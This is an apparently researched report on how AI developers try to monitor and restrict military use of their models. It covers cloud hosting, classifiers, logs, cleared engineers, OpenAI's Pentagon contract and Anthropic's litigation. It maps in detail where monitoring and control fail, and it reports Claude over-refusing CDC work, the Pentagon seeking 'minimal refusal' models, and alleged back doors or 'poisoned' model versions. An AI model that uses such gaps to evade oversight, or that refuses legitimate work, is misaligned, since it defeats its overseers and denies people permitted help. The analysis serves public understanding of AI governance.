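# Cloud-only hosting and embedded engineers as safeguards on military use of AI

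## Where a military AI model runs and who controls it

Companies that train AI models use cloud-only hosting and embedded engineers to try to keep some control over what armed forces do with the models. Under cloud-only hosting, the customer sends its questions to a model in a data centre, and the company does not provide a copy to run on the customer's own machines or on battlefield hardware. Embedded engineers are company staff with security clearances who work alongside the military users. Both arrangements support a usage policy, the written terms on what a customer may not do with the model.

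The developers that train the models and set those policies are mainly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their customer in the best-documented cases is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The argument for cloud hosting is that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor what comes in and stop serving a customer it no longer trusts, but loses both abilities if it ships a copy. This depends on the developer owning the servers, and in military work they often belong to someone else.

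US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon then wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work, on terms that its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes as cloud-only. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies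 would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", although a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were still finalising the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A federal court ruled the ban on Anthropic unlawful in late August, but two weeks later the Pentagon was still poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (11 September 2026).

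### The path of one prompt

Contractors build systems around commercial models for secret work. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains these systems with the example of an analyst who wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The analyst types the question into a chat window. The software searches a library of documents the analyst is cleared to read, picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question, and sends them with the question to a commercial model on secure servers. The model uses that material to write an answer, which appears in the chat window. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The secret documents stay in the library and are never used to train the model. Operators often set such systems to erase the question and answer when the session ends.

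Someone could record, check or stop the prompt at several points on this route. The first is the chat platform, whose operator knows who is asking and can refuse a request based on clearance or keep a history of the conversation. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) advises builders of such software to secure and encrypt both the conversation history and the store of prompts. But if the operator chooses to erase sessions, nobody can review them later, regardless of the usage policy.

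The prompt then reaches the hosting service, the software that feeds it to the model. Here, separate programs called classifiers can score prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use. Some classifiers run while the user waits and can hold back an answer, while others check stored traffic later. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's commercial service for hosted models, checks stored traffic for misuse of most OpenAI models and Anthropic's newest ones, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It keeps flagged OpenAI traffic, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read the flagged Claude traffic. The user already has the answer by the time stored traffic is checked, but AWS can still demand an explanation and suspend the account.

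Microsoft staff can also read flagged prompts on its commercial cloud. Microsoft says that employees need a manager's approval and a secure workstation to do so, and that there is no human review for customers approved for modified monitoring. It acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

The last safeguard is the model itself. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this behavior is part of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it works even when the model has no connection to anyone. But it can also block legitimate requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and that Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to resolve the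 problem.

Developers call these layers a safety stack, and each catches things the others miss. A trained refusal responds to a single conversation. A classifier can enforce a rule that the developer wrote after training. Logs can reveal misuse that looks innocent in a single prompt. One request to summarise a person's purchases and travel could be ordinary office work, but ten thousand such requests are surveillance, and only someone who can read across the log would notice. Some layers do very little. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

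### From the developer's servers to the edge

How much of the safety stack a developer can operate depends on where the model runs. The arrangement closest to the developer is its own commercial cloud, where it runs the service, writes and updates the classifiers, and reads whatever logs its privacy terms allow. Google is the clearest example, since it runs Gemini on its own cloud.

A government region of a commercial cloud is a set of separate data centres that a cloud company reserves for public bodies. Microsoft has offered OpenAI models this way from regions in Arizona and Virginia. In documentation that dates from the GPT-4o generation of models, Microsoft tells government customers that some of its abuse monitoring is off and that they must take reasonable measures to detect and limit misuse. The content filters are on by default, but a customer can apply to have them modified. Much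 of the responsibility for policing use has therefore passed to the customer, even on systems that handle no secret information.

A classified cloud is a group of data centres for secret or top-secret work, cut off from the public internet, where cleared staff work under government rules. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) announced that OpenAI's models had permission to run in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, almost a year before OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Even so, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* reported that in late February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model (one of the most capable models) that the Pentagon had made available on classified networks.

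A model can also run on-premises, on hardware in the customer's own facilities. Under the Pentagon's rules, on-premises and cloud hosting can overlap. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) authorises cloud services for the Pentagon. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) counts a cloud service in a commercial building as on-premises if Pentagon staff and Pentagon security policies directly control the space. A promise of "cloud-only" hosting therefore does not, on its own, establish who controls the machines.

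The edge is hardware at or near the point of use, such as a drone, a vehicle, a ship or a field laptop. It may have to work without a connection, so the model's weights must then be on the device. OpenAI excluded edge devices from its agreement because they could be used for autonomous lethal weapons. Anyone may download open-weight models and run them in any of these places from the day of release, without the developer's help. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the May agreements deliberately included open-source providers, which Breaking Defense noted was a new effort for the department.

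### Impact Levels and air gaps

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a leak, corruption or outage would do. DISA defines four levels. Level 2 is for unclassified information outside the controlled categories, and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 adds controlled information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret, and is limited to clouds reserved for the Pentagon or the federal government that either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. DISA's guide does not cover information above Secret. "Impact Level 7", which appears in the Pentagon's May announcement, is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense.

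These levels do not govern what a user may ask a model. An authorisation at Level 5, such as Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, or at Level 6, such as Microsoft's, means that the data is reasonably safe from theft and espionage. It does not cover compliance with a developer's usage policy, which nobody has assessed.

Several of the rules work against vendor oversight. Pentagon systems must be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon customer controls, partly because DISA worries about snooping by the cloud company's own employees. The customer can destroy the data by destroying the keys, without the cloud company's cooperation. From Level 4 up, DISA expects the cloud provider, the Pentagon customer and the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff to share the work of spotting incidents, but gives the developer of a hosted model no role.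 These are sensible security measures, but encryption that keeps curious employees out of the logs also keeps auditors out. Some monitoring is still possible while the model is running, because it has to work on readable text and a classifier running beside it can score the prompt.

An air-gapped system has no network link to the outside, so data and updates enter or leave only through an approved transfer. A log of intelligence analysts' questions is likely to be as secret as the material they ask about, so it stays inside the system. The developer learns what the log contains only if the government releases it or a cleared employee reads it on site.

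Getting updates into an air-gapped network is also difficult. A developer can adjust a classifier on its own commercial service whenever it likes, but behind an air gap the new version has to arrive as a package and pass whatever tests the customer sets. For each new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluations that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. The new model replaces the old one entirely, because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software. Approval takes a while even for unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for such work, on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, described the integration as long-anticipated. The customer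 does benefit from the delay, because its model will not change overnight.

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside systems, so information passes between it and the vendor mainly through people. This is much of the appeal of the forward-deployed engineer, a vendor's employee who works inside the customer's organisation to fit the product to its tasks. An engineer with a security clearance may be able to see things the vendor could not monitor remotely. The contract and secrecy rules determine whether that engineer may open the logs or tell anyone at the company what is in them.

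### Three parties in one cloud

A hosted military model involves at least three parties: the developer, the cloud provider that runs the data centre, and the government operator that decides who uses the system and for what. A contractor often operates a platform on top of the model. Claude came to the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir, a defence software company, operated the platform and AWS operated the cloud, as German recounts.

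The cloud provider's existing government work also helped decide which model the Pentagon deployed first. Amazon had been building secure data centres for US intelligence agencies since 2013, and it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. OpenAI's primary cloud partner was Microsoft, and xAI's was Oracle. Of the four developers with $200 million awards, only Google was clearly its own cloud provider.

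Under AWS's commercial terms, a developer may see little of how its own model is used. AWS runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* page included an exception. Customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to let AWS share prompts and answers with Anthropic, for retention of up to 30 days. Under the current version, AWS keeps the Fable 5 traffic and may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. Fable 5 stayed on the same cloud while a setting and the terms behind it changed.

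Anthropic did keep some indirect influence. AWS carries out the human review because Anthropic requires it as a condition of access, and Anthropic decides which customers may have an exemption from data retention. These terms are for commercial customers, however, and a military customer with a classified cloud has far more bargaining power and far stronger reasons to keep outsiders from seeing its prompts.

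### The four powers

Any claim that hosting gives a developer control is a claim about four powers. *Seeing* a use requires learning what users ask in enough detail to recognise a forbidden purpose. *Blocking* it requires a refusal or a classifier that stops the answer before it reaches the user. *Changing* the model means altering its behaviour after delivery, with a new version or filter. *Withdrawing* it means ending the customer's use.

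"Withdrawal" can mean switching off a running model, ending a contract or declining to supply the next version. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but that is a legal right, and someone would still have to turn the model off. If only the government or its contractor can do that, the developer may have to go to court to enforce the termination. Ending a contract can hurt the government even if the developer cannot shut the model off. Sources told Defense One that the Pentagon would need three months, and perhaps a year or more, to replace Claude.

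The entries below are expectations based on the set-up alone. They assume that the developer does not own the cloud in any set-up beyond its own commercial service. A contract could raise or lower any entry, and Google, which is its own cloud provider, should do better in a government region or a classified cloud.

| Where the model runs | See | Block | Change | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own commercial cloud | Yes, within its privacy terms | Yes, in real time | Yes, at will | Yes, at once |
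| Government region of a commercial cloud | Little; others hold the logs | Partly; the customer can ask for weaker filters | Yes, through the cloud provider and after approval | Yes, through the cloud provider |
| Classified cloud | Only through cleared staff or released logs | Only with refusals, or classifiers running inside | Only if the government accepts a new version | By contract; others hold the switch |
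| On-premises hardware | Only if the customer reports it | Refusals, and filters the customer leaves on | Only if the customer installs the update | Can end support; the copy still runs |
| Edge | No, while disconnected | Refusals, and any filter on the device | Only when the device reconnects or comes in for service | No, for copies already in the field |

Trained refusals appear in every row of the "block" column because they are part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model runs. But anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can retrain the model to drop them.

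## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon: cloud hosting and its own safety stack

OpenAI made cloud hosting central to its case for working on classified networks. It reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 and published an account of the terms the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance.

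OpenAI sets three red lines: the Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens on their conduct. OpenAI relies on the contract, cloud-only hosting, a safety stack that it runs itself, and staff with security clearances to enforce these limits. It says it keeps full discretion over the safety stack and will not supply models without safety training.

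OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Outsiders would need both companies' full contracts to check that, and OpenAI has published only a few clauses of its contract.

### What the published clauses do

The published contract language begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and the published text gives OpenAI no say over the protocols.

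The Pentagon's promise in the weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which rules out any use of the technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Pentagon agrees not to use the system to direct them independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Likewise, the promise about high-stakes decisions covers only those that existing rules already reserve for a human. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only for its requirement that such systems pass rigorous testing before deployment.

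The original surveillance terms mostly restate existing law. The Pentagon agreed to follow the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), two intelligence statutes, an executive order on intelligence work and its own directives when handling private information. It also agreed to stay out of domestic law enforcement except where the law lets the military take part, and not to conduct "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a phrase that arguably allows any monitoring with some constraint.

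Existing law leaves a large gap in protection against mass surveillance. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers. He said that buying enough of this data and analysing it with AI may amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

The wording of 2 March addresses that gap. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons, including with personal data bought commercially. This is the only published term in which the Pentagon appears to give up something the law allows, so the critics won a concession. But the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this was a "get out of jail free card". Intent is hard to infer from a prompt, and an analyst who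 collects thousands of Americans' records while looking for a foreign agent can say, perhaps honestly, that collecting those records was incidental.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the revised agreement as of 3 March, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

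Two other assurances go further than the contract language OpenAI has published. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI quoted on 2 March contain no such exclusion. OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text dates the weapons directive to January 2023, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which would ordinarily include later laws and directives. Other clauses may fix the date. A former Justice Department national security lawyer told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the surveillance question only by releasing the contract.

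None of the quoted clauses gives OpenAI a power of its own. In its description of the deal, OpenAI says that it has discretion over the safety stack, that it can update classifiers and that its cleared staff have a role. Unpublished clauses may give it these rights. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it would first have to be able to find out about the breach.

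### Whose cloud, and whether it is running

OpenAI's account of the agreement does not name a cloud provider, but the best evidence suggests it is AWS. On 17 March 2026, Sriram reported for Reuters that OpenAI had signed a contract to sell its models to US defence and government agencies through AWS for classified and unclassified work. The contract would enable OpenAI to support the Pentagon under the February deal. OpenAI had already revised its agreement with Microsoft to let it sell to national security customers through rival clouds. Microsoft is still a possible host, because its Secret and Top Secret clouds have had permission to run OpenAI's models since 2025.

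It is harder to establish whether the classified service was running. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon's May announcement did not say when the models would be available. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Later that month AWS announced approval for OpenAI models at Impact Levels 4 and 5, neither of which covers secret information, in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On 31 August Military Times (2026) described the Pentagon as still developing and testing its classified AI capabilities.

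By 11 September, however, shortly before the move off Claude was due, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, Vincent reported. OpenAI's models were probably in classified use by then or close to it, but no public source confirms this or identifies the network or cloud involved.

The slow pace is normal. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

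ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, is separate from the deployment covered by the classified agreement. OpenAI announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), before that agreement existed. According to the Department of War, it handles controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, for work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials at both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat. Its launch is therefore little guide to the safeguards on a secret network. However, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said the department wants to extend GenAI.mil to classified levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

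If AWS is the classified host, its usual terms cast doubt on OpenAI's claims. In a 2025 post about Claude in its Top Secret cloud, AWS said that its Bedrock service does not retain customers' prompts or share them with any model's developer. On those terms OpenAI would have no log to read, though it may have negotiated different ones. A classifier could still score prompts without a log, but a person at OpenAI could not check what happened from the score alone.

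### What it would take to "independently verify" the red lines

OpenAI says that its deployment architecture "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". This was partly a plan in March, when Fortune reported that OpenAI would enforce the red lines through both the contract language and technical systems it "plans to build".

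To support this claim on a classified network that another company hosts and the government controls, OpenAI would need several things that it does not get automatically. The claim would be easy to believe if it were about OpenAI's own commercial servers.

| What verification needs | What is public |
|---|---|
| A record of prompts and answers, kept long enough to review | Nothing specific to OpenAI; AWS's 2025 terms for Claude in its Top Secret cloud provided for no retention |
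| Cleared staff who may read the record and act on it | OpenAI promises cleared engineers and researchers, but has not said how many or what they may read |
| A way to install new classifiers | OpenAI says it will update them, but has described no procedure or timetable |
| Knowledge of how the military used an answer | The 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to brief developers on its operations, but leave the choice to the Pentagon |

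OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", which could mean anything from reading flagged conversations every morning to attending a monthly meeting about the system's performance. Only a researcher who reads the conversations could detect a forbidden use. Even that researcher might be unable to tell uncleared executives what the prompt was about, though those executives would presumably have to decide whether to terminate the contract.

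Updates to a classifier would also have to pass the government's checks before they entered the network. ChatGPT Mil gives some idea of the delay. Tucker reported that an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched on 31 August. Preparing a model for the portal involves both DISA, which builds the secure environment, and the NSA, which looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A classifier is smaller than a chatbot and might be approved faster, but if OpenAI discovers a new kind of misuse, it may still need more than a week to start screening for it on the classified network.

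OpenAI would also need to know what happened after the model answered. A log might show that the model summarised reports about a building, but not whether someone then bombed it. According to The Intercept, the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025 allowed the Pentagon to give the companies "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions", with the stated purpose of helping them develop technology for military problems. Such briefings could give OpenAI useful context, but they are not independent verification because the Pentagon decides what to disclose.

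The contract may cover some of this in a section that the government has redacted. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

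That heading is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the parties evidently agreed on something about oversight. But the section could equally cover OpenAI's monitoring of military use or the government's supervision of OpenAI's product. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the released documents may be the wrong ones to compare.

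### The arithmetic of rare violations

Even if OpenAI had the logs, the reviewers and the right to update its classifiers, it would still have to find a few violations in a very large amount of ordinary work.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Users send 1,000,000 prompts a day, and 10 of them are violations. The classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts.

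- Violations flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
- Ordinary prompts flagged by mistake: 0.1% of 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Total flags: about 1,009 a day
- Review time at ten minutes per flag: about 10,090 minutes, or 168 hours a day

At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real violation, because ordinary prompts outnumber violations by about 100,000 to one. Reviewing every flag would take 21 people with security clearances working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and one violation a day would still go unnoticed.

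A million prompts a day is high but not absurd. The War Department says more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and sent tens of millions of prompts. That works out to somewhere in the hundreds of thousands a day. Secret networks presumably have fewer users, but AI agents can send many prompts for each task a person gives them.

A better classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 109 flags and 18 hours of review a day, which three people could manage. OpenAI could also use a slower, more careful classifier to sort the flags before anyone reads them. Making a given classifier less sensitive would reduce false alarms too, but the classifier would usually miss more violations. "Running classifiers" could therefore mean serious monitoring or a token effort, depending on error rates and staffing that OpenAI has not published.

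OpenAI could skip the reviewers and have the classifier block every prompt it flags. With the original figures, the classifier would stop nine violations each day and refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 111 for each violation stopped. Some of those requests could be urgent. A military customer would have good reason to object and could cite a contract that permits all lawful purposes.

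### "Full discretion" against "all lawful purposes"

The published terms leave unclear what happens when OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. On one reading, there is no conflict, because the contract limits what the Pentagon may do with the product, while OpenAI decides what the product will do. Similarly, a buyer who may use a car for any lawful purpose cannot demand that the maker remove the speed limiter. On the other reading, permission for lawful use means little if OpenAI can block individual prompts. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over its limits on lawful use, and it is hard to see why it would accept the same limits from OpenAI in software.

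Altman told OpenAI staff that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks* (2026). If the contract has a clause to that effect, OpenAI has the power to block uses. But the Pentagon could still ask OpenAI for a model that refuses less, or take the work to another supplier. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on any one partner "irresponsible" when he announced the May agreements. With several suppliers on the same networks, OpenAI would have to be willing to lose work to companies that block less if it wanted to use its discretion freely.

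The opposite failure occurs when a use crosses a red line but the prompt looks acceptable. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) reported the objection that a classifier cannot confirm that a human reviewed a strike. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank twenty possible targets. The prompt and the answer are the same whether the officer then spends an hour checking the list or passes it on unread. A classifier that reads only the exchange cannot detect the difference, however accurate it is, because the review happens after the model answers.

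The same limit applies to surveillance. A classifier may be able to detect that someone is compiling a profile of a named person, but it usually cannot identify whether that person is an American, whether a court approved the search, or whether the agency bought the data or received it from an ally. Under the contract, these facts can determine whether a use is lawful or forbidden.

OpenAI replies that the layers work together. It says it is "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because of the safety stack, cloud-only hosting, the contract and existing law, and that keeping its own personnel in the loop adds assurance. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on an edge device, which the agreement excludes. OpenAI also told Tucker that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power.

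These replies mainly address a weapon that carries its own model. They do less to address the worry about a target list, which a model can write in a data centre hours before a strike. Cleared staff are a better safeguard here, because an engineer working beside the unit might notice that officers approve every list within seconds, which a classifier could never detect. How much assurance this gives depends on whether OpenAI has an engineer present where officers approve the lists.

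### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The contract papers released in September also contain evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that would seldom refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled "P00003". Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

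OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to such language. He said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss gave a narrower denial, saying that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document made these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the document with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time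 to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date.

Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested to The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. He said he would fully explain how the document came to be released, then stopped replying.

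A mistaken release is quite possible. Contract amendments go through many versions, and a records office could easily send the wrong one. A lawyer confirming the document might have relied on what that office said. But the signed paper of 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, which complicates the company's account. OpenAI could resolve the matter by publishing the version it signed. It did not give The Intercept the full contract.

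Nobody disputes that the Pentagon proposed the wording. If OpenAI rejected it, that is evidence the company had some bargaining power over how its models behave, at least before it signed the classified agreement. If OpenAI accepted it, the company agreed to build models that rarely refuse, and about three weeks later assured the public that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off".

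Even that would not prove the assurance false. "Minimal refusal" could mean a model with almost no limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably refers to "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that no longer refuses legitimate military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes against enemy combatants, and a military model that did the same would be useless for much lawful planning. OpenAI could train the model to refuse less and still use separate classifiers to look for violations of its red lines, though it would then rely on them more. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

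The classified agreement of 27 February contains the same heading on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

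## Claude on classified networks: in the cloud but out of its developer's reach

The best public evidence of how a frontier model runs on a classified network comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. To defend the label, the government had to explain how Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was using it. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it could not, describing a cloud deployment over which it had almost no control.

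The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August by summary judgment, a procedure for cases where the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. The court calls a fact undisputed when the government offered no evidence against it; no judge inspected the network. The government's failure to contest the point is still fairly strong evidence, because although Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, the Pentagon had access to the systems and good reason to prove the company wrong. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, reasoning that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

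### How Claude Gov reached its users

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic trained these models to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse to work with, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington case. The district court found that Anthropic's only role in the deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and that users reached Claude through "partner platforms", which the court did not name. According to press accounts, an analyst who asked Claude a question was using Palantir's software on Amazon's computers under the Pentagon's security rules.

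Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that national security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, authorised Claude for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The Palantir partnership made Claude the first frontier model to reach Level 6, according to the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute's *Interactive Timeline* (2026), though the district court's findings do not mention that level. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects but did not give it access to what users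 typed.

### Seeing and blocking

Anthropic can see and block a great deal on its commercial service. It runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to spot a particular kind of violation during the conversation. Staff also review some cases. For a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, classifiers read both the prompt and the answer and can stop the answer. The commercial policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* also lets Anthropic slow down, suspend or terminate an account and alter what the model returns.

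Very little of this carried over to Claude Gov. Its monitor scored prompts for risk but could not intervene, and the district court found that Anthropic could read neither the scores nor the prompts. The scores may have been useful to whoever ran the platform, but they were of no use to Anthropic. In sworn statements that it quoted to the appeals court, Anthropic said it could not operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" after deployment.

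The usage policy was looser than the commercial one to begin with. By January 2026 the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the district court called it "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could learn of a breach only if someone inside the system reported it, and doing so might be illegal.

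Trained refusals are a partial exception, and Claude Gov presumably refused some requests. But the court did not find that Anthropic had trained it to refuse either of the two forbidden uses, and it is hard to see how training alone could have enforced those bans. Like a classifier, a model works from the current exchange, which doesn't show whether a human review will follow or whether the request is part of a pattern across thousands of others.

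### "No back door or remote kill switch"

The government at first argued that Anthropic had much more control over Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He also raised "drift", the possibility that Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and said that the model might contain back doors.

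Anthropic denied all of this under oath. It said that it has "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and that it cannot push changes the Pentagon has not approved. The company also says that a deployed model is static. A commercial chatbot's behaviour may change from month to month because the developer replaces the model or adjusts the software around it, but an untouched copy of the weights will keep behaving the same way.

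The government's account of the danger changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | The government's position |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Michael's memorandum: Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation |
| 17 March | Michael's first declaration: it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation |
| 24 March | Michael's second declaration: the risk lies in updates to the model; the claim about a shutdown is gone |
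| By 22 April | A new declaration in the Washington case: Anthropic can affect its models both before and after delivery |
| Summary judgment briefs, before the August ruling | The threat is a "poisoned" new version; real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" |

In August the district court wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to deployed models. The Pentagon had also started auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

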